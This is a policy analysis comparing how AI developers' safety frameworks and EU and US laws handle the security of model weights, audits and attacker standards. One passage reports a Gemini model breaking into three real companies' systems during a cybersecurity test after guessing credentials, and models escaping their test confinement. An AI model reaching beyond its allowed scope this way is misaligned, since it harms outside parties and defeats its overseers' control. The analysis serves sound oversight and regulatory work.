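The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology. It lists types of controls, including layered defenses, restricted access and secure software development, and calls for regular validation by third-party auditors. This is a clearer commitment to outside checking than the EU code's. But the framework doesn't specify how capable an attacker the controls should stop, so an auditor has to judge them against general standards or OpenAI's own threat analysis. If a model reached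 "Critical" capability, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate protections.

By contrast, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and lists almost no controls itself. It recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research.

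For a comparable biological danger, Anthropic's 2025 standard aimed to stop organized crime, whereas SL2 is meant to stop only a lone professional. Google's actual defenses are probably much stronger than SL2, since state hackers have long targeted it, but its framework doesn't commit it to keeping them that strong. The harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on which company lost it, so this difference is a good argument for a common minimum standard that specifies which attackers every developer should be able to stop. Google also made its adoption of these protections depend partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which may be commercially reasonable but makes the framework less firm than it first looks.

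### What outsiders have found

No major developer appears to have published the full results of an outside team's attempt to steal its model weights. The companies do have certificates under general standards such as ISO 27001. Auditors award these to companies that manage security systematically, which is useful but doesn't show whether a crime syndicate could break in.

In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). With the summer's other incidents, this meant that three leading developers had failed to confine their own models during testing.

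This shows that boundaries the companies relied on were weaker than they thought, but it doesn't establish that anyone could have stolen the weights. An agent usually works in a sandbox and sends requests to a separate server that holds the model, so escaping the sandbox doesn't by itself give the agent a copy. According to Huxiu's commentary, OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications in May and let training continue. If so, a control list that requires monitoring without a response deadline would not have helped, because the company detected a problem but didn't act on it.

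### Principles now and rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues set out the case for starting with general standards in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to follow a particular test protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, particularly when the regulator doesn't yet know which behavior would reduce the risk, but supervising them takes more resources.

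"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments begin by mandating principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

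Coglianese and Crum argued in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed requirements, and that regulators should make companies analyze and manage their own risks. This extends Coglianese's earlier work on management-based regulation, a model that SB 53 largely follows.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quoted the International AI Safety Report, which said that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared (California State Assembly).

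A common objection to vague standards is that they let developers judge their own compliance. Anthropic's 2025 revision is a good example, since the company narrowed a standard it had written itself and announced eight days later that it had met it. This doesn't prove bad faith, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company corrected an unrealistic requirement or weakened it for convenience. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a minimum attacker that developers must defend against, which would prevent that kind of weakening.

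*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors with deep access to non-public information verify companies' claims about safety and security. This would catch a company that doesn't do what it promised. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and if the only one is the company's own policy, they may certify that the company kept an undemanding promise.

Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this objection, because they wanted close oversight from the beginning. Lawmakers have adopted their first recommendation more readily than the other two. California requires a framework but has no inspectors who test developers' networks. The EU has a stronger regulator, but so far it has enforced its rules mostly by asking questions.

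The assumption that practices are too new for rules also holds for only part of security. Multifactor login, encryption and prompt removal of former employees' accounts are mature, and a regulator could require them now. Methods for protecting weights while a chip is using them, or for limiting outgoing data without badly degrading a product, are much less settled. Schuett and colleagues expect the right degree of detail to vary between requirements. A regulator could also require a test, such as a staged theft of a dummy model, before it knows the best controls, and let the developer decide how to stop the testers.

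The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already turns the code's general measure on who manages risk within a company into a "detailed checklist". It covers management rather than cybersecurity, but the Commission could fill the code's largest gap in a similar way, without adding any controls, by specifying for the Security Goal the skill, time and access that developers should assume each type of attacker has.

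### The instruments compared

The company rows describe the published versions discussed above.

| Instrument | Names an attacker? | Lists controls? | Requires a test? | Provides for outside checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer chooses; must include non-state attackers and insiders | Yes, 25, with alternatives allowed | Yes, "frequent red-teaming", with no pass mark | AI Office receives reports; independent review if internal expertise is inadequate |
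| SB 53 | No | No | No | Developer describes its use of third parties; attorney general enforces |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | No | State office oversees developers; no required security audit |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Yes, with stated exclusions | Yes, by type | Yes, expert red-teaming on the company's schedule | Independent testing and validation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Mainly in recommendations for the industry | Goals in a separate roadmap | No fixed security test | Outside review of some risk reports |
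| OpenAI (April 2025) | No set level | Yes, by type | Regular validation, with no specified attack | Third-party auditors |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Yes, through RAND's levels | No, refers to RAND | No fixed security test | At the company's discretion |
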